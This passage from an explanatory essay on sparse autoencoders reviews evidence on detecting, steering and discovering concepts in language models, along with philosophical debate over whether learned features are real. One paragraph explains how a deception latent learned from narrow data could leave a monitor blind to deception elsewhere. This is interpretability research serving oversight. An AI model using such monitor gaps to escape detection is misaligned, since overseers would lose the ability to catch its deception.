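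These gaps help explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They report that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

It's also unclear how much of the simplification comes from using latents. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave more interpretable units than neurons at comparable sparsity and accuracy. But Arora and colleagues cite their earlier finding that circuits made of ordinary neurons are about as sparse as those made of SAE latents. The two findings are compatible if latents make the parts of a circuit easier to name without making the circuit much smaller.

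### Detecting and steering known concepts

If latents are the network's own units, they should be useful for detecting a concept or changing the model's behaviour. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAE latents did worse than a simpler method, a linear probe, at detecting harmful requests. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen. A single latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The concept was therefore available along one direction in the activations, while the SAE had spread it over many latents.

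AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 models. SAEs did worse at detection than the difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and SAEs were again not competitive. The benchmark took its concepts from the labels of SAE latents, so a latent with an inaccurate label would fail even if it represented something real.

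Steering also depends on which latents are chosen. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that reflect the input from latents that affect the output. A latent that fires on texts about a subject won't necessarily make the model write about it. When they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. The poor steering result therefore came partly from labels that describe when a latent fires rather than how it affects the output. This finding doesn't change DeepMind's result, which concerned detection.

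### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

A probe has an advantage in these comparisons because someone has already named the concept and collected examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use this point to defend SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They accept that other methods may be better for acting on a known concept, but argue that SAEs are powerful tools for finding unspecified ones. They say most of the negative results concern the first task and most of the positive results concern the second.

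A result from Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this argument. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them there changed the final word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. A probe for planned words could have detected this planning too, but only if someone had thought to train one. The researchers found such latents in about half of the poems they examined, and can't tell whether the model didn't plan the others or the transcoder lacked the right latents.

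Patel and colleagues tried a broader search, annotating graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A language model rated how interesting they were, and the researchers read the top ten and found two that seemed worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and latents for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

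Splitting does less harm in this kind of search, because one fragment of a concept can be enough for a researcher to notice the concept. But she still needs other methods to find out how far it extends.

### Combinations that a sum leaves out

All of these methods rely on independent additivity, since they add up the contributions of separate latents. Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that such a sum misses information about how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis", and adding a fixed contribution for each word gives neither meaning.

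Claflin first trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The second model has a linear part, which adds a fixed correction for each latent, and a part for pairs:

Σᵢ<ⱼ vᵢvⱼfᵢfⱼ

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i, and the learned numbers vᵢ determine how strongly that latent interacts with the others. A pair contributes only when both latents are active.

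Together, the two parts reduced the error by 23.4 per cent, but 95.5 per cent of the correction came from the linear part. The linear part isn't evidence of interactions, because an SAE's decoder already adds a fixed vector for each latent. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE could learn some of the linear part.

Training the SAE and both parts together reduced the error by 41.3 per cent compared with an ordinary SAE. Replacing the real activations with reconstructions shifts the model's predictions. The pair part alone reduced this shift by 8.6 per cent, while both parts reduced it by 51.9 per cent.

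Claflin also used another SAE to decompose the learned interactions, then changed the value of one of its latents. He measured how this changed the model's scores for four sets of possible next words, one for each combination of formal or casual and high or low emotion. The effect on a set depended on its combination of formality and emotion, not just on each one separately (p = 0.027). He had picked this latent from 7,500 because its activation varied most with the formality and emotion of the test texts, so the result needs repeating with other latents. The evidence so far comes from one layer of one model, and suggests that interactions exist but account for little of what SAEs miss.

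### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights, which determine how it computes, rather than from its activations, which are the results of that computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split the weights into components that must add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. The aim is a minimal description of the network's mechanisms, much as Ayonrinde and colleagues sought a minimal description of its activations.

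A later version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), divides each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. It learns which pieces an input needs by randomly weakening the others and checking that the output stays the same. Training therefore tests each piece causally, which ordinary SAE training does not do.

The full list of pieces can take more numbers to write down than the original matrix. GPT-2 Small has weight matrices of 768 by 3,072, each with about 2.4 million numbers. A piece takes 768 + 3,072, or 3,840 numbers, and a matrix of full rank needs at least 768 pieces, or about 2.9 million numbers. As with an SAE, any saving has to come from each input using only a few pieces.

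Both papers recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, and the later method handled slightly larger networks and was less sensitive to its settings. Because the mechanisms were already known, recovering them is a stricter test than reading labels. But these results don't show that the weights of a large language model divide into parts that people can name, or that few enough of those parts would be active at once for a person to follow.

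## Are features real, or only a convenient description?

A researcher who only wants to detect harmful requests can use a probe and ignore latents, but one who wants to know what a network contains has to decide whether the latents in a dictionary correspond to parts of that network. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

Realists think that features are the network's own units and that a good method would discover them. Bereska and Gavves compare features to the cells of an organism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists can't see but need in order to explain what they do see. A realist doesn't have to trust SAEs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how a network stores its features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also assume that there are correct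 latents to find when they warn that the wrong L0 produces incorrect ones.

Pragmatists regard a dictionary as a summary that researchers choose for a purpose. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for a "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. A neuron's firing is one step in an account of a brain circuit, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change a network's behaviour. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if one assumes that a single dictionary is correct.

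This defence works better for some splits than for others. A dictionary with a latent for "animal" and another with a latent for "bird" can both be right, at different levels of detail. But a latent labelled "animal" that doesn't fire on birds isn't right at either level.

The two positions also overlap, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do and how precise it needs to be. Unlike the pragmatists, they require the steps of an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations, not just its outputs.

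### Products of the method or the data

A third possibility is that latents reflect the SAE or its training text more than the network. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model trained without Wikipedia and an SAE trained on that model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format because this helps compress the activations, even though representing that format would not have helped the model during its own training. Similarly, an SAE trained on strategy games might learn a latent for strategic deception when the model uses a broader feature for power dynamics. Someone who monitored the model with this latent would miss deception in other settings.

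*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives rules that the latents of an ideal dictionary must follow, whatever network it describes. One rule is that no latent fires only when another is active. A network could have nested concepts, such as "bird" within "animal", but an ideal dictionary couldn't have a "bird" latent that fires only when its "animal" latent does. Finding no such pair in a dictionary therefore doesn't show that the network lacks nested concepts.

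Dorrell also found that real SAEs follow these rules on their training data but break them more as the test data become less like the training data. This shows that a dictionary is fitted to its data, but it doesn't prove that the latents are artefacts. In a collection of texts about San Francisco, even a perfect latent for the Golden Gate Bridge might fire only when a latent for the city does.

Every method relies on assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who trains an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear. Anyone who uses TopK also assumes that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important.

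### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, criticised realism in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). The hypothesis is that a network represents everything as directions, and that each direction stands for something a person can understand on its own. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Smith doubts that many researchers would defend the hypothesis outright, but some of their plans depend on it, such as listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe.

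Whether a network represents information as directions is independent of whether people can understand what it represents. A network could use only directions, many of which make no sense to people, or it could represent understandable concepts in a format more complicated than directions.

Smith's main objections concern the catalogue of features. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, Funes has a perfect memory but can't think in general terms. He gives every number its own name and doesn't see that this is the opposite of a number system. A dictionary can grow in the same way until it has one latent for every piece of data.

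Some of a network's units may also play a clear role without corresponding to anything in the input, like the counter that a computer program often keeps when it repeats a step. Researchers who read the texts on which such a unit fires would probably call it uninterpretable.

A correct label can also leave unexplained how a network recognises something. A feature labelled "Arabic" might respond only to the letters of the alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

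A network may represent something without having a unit for it. Smith takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program could look up the rule for how a knight moves, but some part of it would still have to apply the rule. If applying a rule always required another stored rule, the process would never end, so some parts must behave correctly without a stored rule. Features might then be by-products of a network's circuits instead of their building blocks.

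This argument refutes the idea that a network understands a concept just by activating a latent for it, but not the weaker claim that the network works mostly with directions, whatever they mean. In a later review of his post, Smith called this weaker claim more defensible, though he remained sceptical. He also wrote that he should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong", and that fewer researchers now held it. He considers SAEs useful mainly for exploration.

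Smith noted in the discussion of his post that strong versions of the hypothesis predict that a wide enough SAE will converge on a fixed set of features. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues found that some latents in embedding models persist across dictionary sizes, which is partial evidence, but about 30 per cent of latents did not persist even in their best case.

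### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) addresses a similar dispute, over whether beliefs are real things in the head or useful fictions, and proposes a position in between, based on compression. Dennett used a program that prints ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, to make 900-dot frames of five black bars with different amounts of noise. He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data, including any exceptions, is shorter than a list of every dot.

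Suppose 10,000 bits follow a simple rule except in some places. A sender can list every bit, which takes 10,000 bits, or send the rule and mark the exceptions. If a share p of the bits are exceptions at random places, an ideal code needs about 10,000 × H(p) bits to mark them, where H(p) is the formula used earlier for latents that are either on or off.

| Exceptions | Bits to mark them | Bits left for the rule |
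|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 808 | 9,192 |
| 10% | 4,690 | 5,310 |
| 20% | 7,219 | 2,781 |
| 45% | 9,928 | 72 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 0 |

The description takes about 808 bits with 1 per cent exceptions and about 7,219 bits with 20 per cent, plus the length of the rule in each case. The pattern weakens gradually as exceptions increase, but it remains real as long as the rule takes fewer bits than the limit in the last column. At 50 per cent exceptions, the rule does not shorten the description.

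The result depends on encoding the exceptions efficiently. Each exception's position takes 13.3 bits to specify, so a plain list of 2,000 exceptions would take about 26,600 bits, far more than the data itself. Dennett counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, even if nobody has found it.

By this standard, a general latent that misses some cases can still pick out a real pattern. Two different patterns in the same data can both be real. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple rule and tolerates many errors, and Brown, who uses a complicated rule and makes few. If Jones has 20 per cent exceptions and Brown 5 per cent, Brown needs 4,355 fewer bits to mark his. If his rule is that much longer, the two descriptions are the same length. Both men could make money by betting on the next bit. Which pattern is better depends on how much errors matter and how much effort each rule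 takes.

Choosing between a small dictionary and a large one involves a similar trade-off. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained gives a shorter code than the largest, but with more error. Dennett goes further and argues that two interpretations of a person's beliefs could both predict that person's behavior well in the long run but disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to settle which is right.

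Dennett's test is easy to pass, though. The SAE for GPT-2 gives a much shorter description than the raw numbers, but so does an ideal dense code of equal accuracy, which has no nameable parts. Passing the test shows that the activations contain a pattern, but not that the network uses it.

Dennett also shows that similar patterns can have different causes. He made a second set of bars by scattering dots most densely around five positions, without sharp edges. He then created the edges with a filter that repeatedly set small groups of dots to the colour of the majority. The pressure for sparsity could have a similar effect when an SAE divides a smooth curve into separate latents. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to describe such data as bars, a view that a pragmatist would accept but a realist would reject.

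*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a system as having the pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program can make that interpretation. A reliable latent in GPT-2 would do well, since a program needs only 768 weights and an offset to read it. After absorption, the program must also include every latent that has taken over part of the general concept, so it is longer.

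*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to grammar, arguing that linguistic theory can describe a real pattern even if no circuit in a brain or network matches it. The paper also expresses scepticism that interpretability will give clear answers about which algorithms a network really uses.

### Does a long list unify anything?

A short description can still consist of unrelated items, and many philosophers want explanations to connect things. In 1974, Michael Friedman proposed that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, derives several gas laws from the motion of molecules. In 1981, Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of reasoning instead, so that a theory unifies if it reaches many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. The patterns must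 also restrict what we can put into them, because otherwise "it happened because God wanted it to" would unify everything.

By Friedman's count, a dictionary of 25,000 labeled latents does badly, because each label is a separate fact to learn. It seems to do better by Kitcher's count, since one pattern covers every latent: the activation contains this direction because the input contains this concept. But this pattern is not very restrictive, because a researcher can add another latent whenever part of an activation remains unexplained, and latents from random networks fit it too.

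A dictionary of many thousands of latents could meet the ideal of unification, but only if researchers also find a small number of rules for how the latents combine. A language has many thousands of words, but a much smaller set of grammatical rules covers how they combine. Similarly, the latents for decades and final digits unify the years in Kitcher's sense, because the same two-part pattern covers every year.

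In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly compare cataloguing features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They propose explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and use them to rate several interpretability methods. They rate SAEs well on falsifiability, moderately on being "hard to vary", and poorly on unification and the use of general laws. These ratings are judgments based on a rubric, not measurements.

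An explanation is hard to vary if no small change improves the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. SAEs fall short of this standard partly because some latents help to reconstruct activations but have little effect on the network's output, so changing them would hardly affect the account of the network's behaviour. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary or allow more latents to be active without a clear reason.

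Ayonrinde and Jaburi define unification mathematically too, as the expected value of

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the observations. Suppose E implies that two coins always land the same way, with heads and tails equally likely. The probability of two heads is then ½, while the product of the separate probabilities is ¼, so the score is 1 bit. But if E predicts both results with certainty, every probability is 1 and the score is zero. The formula therefore measures how strongly an explanation links observations, not whether it derives many conclusions from few patterns.

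### The no-miracles argument

The best-known argument for scientific realism, which Hilary Putnam made famous, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. For example, satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, so the fact that it works is a reason to believe the theory. The argument also supports the existence of the things that successful theories describe, such as electrons.

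Features have had successes of this kind. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" latents with "California" latents, the model's output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a latent is real when latents that are not real would also pass. Suppose a researcher gives a latent a 50 per cent chance of being real, and real latents pass a test 90 per cent of the time. If latents that are not real pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability to 90 per cent. If they pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to 53 per cent. The random controls of Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some standard tests are closer to the second case.

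Different dictionaries can also succeed about equally well, so the no-miracles argument would support the latents in all of them. Over 100,000 latents each appeared in only one of Paulo and Belrose's nine training runs, and all of these would count as real features. A realist could accept this, but she would have to give up the idea that any one dictionary lists all the network's features.

A more cautious realist would believe only in the parts of a theory that make it succeed. Given what Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2, the argument supports believing in stable latents and shared regions more than in whole dictionaries. Even a stable latent, however, could be a composite such as "blue square".

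This problem extends beyond SAEs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that explained how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they proposed were incompatible.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument to support a different claim, that the activations of networks that generalise well correspond to things in the world. That could be true even if no SAE had a latent for any of those things.

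### Information, use and error

A description's success doesn't show what a particular latent represents. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

Probes and tests of labels provide evidence about what information a network's activations carry. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 passages were about dogs, and a latent fired on 57 of these and on 3 others. Without the latent, the uncertainty about whether a passage is about dogs is 0.469 bits. Knowing whether the latent fires reduces this to 0.269 bits, which removes 43 per cent of the uncertainty even though the latent misses many of the dog passages.

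Carrying information about something is a low standard for representing it, since even a latent for "dog" in a random network carries information about dogs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to a philosophical tradition that explains representation by this kind of information, which smoke also carries about fire.

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and check whether the network does worse, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" latent in Gemma. The result applies to a particular task. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a feature may predict a text's sentiment, help steer it, or play a part in the model's own judgment of it, and each claim needs its own test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making the criteria depend on the task, because this makes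 claims about representation less general.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers insert information where it doesn't belong and check whether the network makes the corresponding mistake. When the model answered "Sacramento," for example, it treated Dallas as if it were in California. Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* argues that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing and so doesn't belong on the list of criteria. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own purposes.

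The possibility of error does help in interpreting absorption. If the "starts with S" latent were Gemma's representation of that property, Gemma should get the first letter of "short" wrong when the latent fails to fire. But Gemma names the letter correctly, using the component stored in the "short" latent. The direction is therefore the better candidate for the representation, since it carries the information whether or not the "starts with S" latent fires. That latent only partly detects the direction. Williams and colleagues recommend separating a representation's content, here "starts with S", from its vehicle, the part of the network that carries the content. An SAE can identify the correct content but misidentify the vehicle.

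### What would count as a refutation

Smith proposes testing the strong feature hypothesis by looking for a mechanism that clearly does something in the network but doesn't fit the model of separate directions. He cites the circular representation of weekdays as evidence against one-dimensional features. A realist can reply that the circle is itself a feature, but realism becomes harder to refute each time realists broaden the definition of a feature.

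Realists who expect dictionaries to converge should also consider their view refuted if latents keep changing even when there are plenty of them and enough can be active at once. For the test to be fair, they would have to say in advance how many are enough.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* suggests a test that doesn't depend on agreement between dictionaries. Researchers would receive five real SAE features and five made-up ones with similar properties, and would have to identify the real ones without using the dataset. A random guess would be right one time in 252. Researchers can pass this test in toy models because the weights are visibly adapted to the features. If they repeatedly failed with large models, realists would have little reason to say that the SAE features belong to the network and not to the data.

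A pragmatist would give up SAEs for a particular purpose if another method worked better, as DeepMind's probe did at detecting harmful requests. She can still defend them for other purposes, such as finding unexpected concepts, but if she chooses the purpose only after seeing the results, no result can count against her view. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies a broader test, treating the idea that networks have understandable explanations as a hope. If repeated attempts to find a shorter description of a network fail, it takes that as a sign that the hope is mistaken for that network.

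At least some latents are more than artefacts of the method used to find them. For example, a probe found a "starts with S" direction in Gemma without relying on an SAE. Most stable latents also disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights. These results don't show which latents are artefacts, so researchers have to test latents individually.
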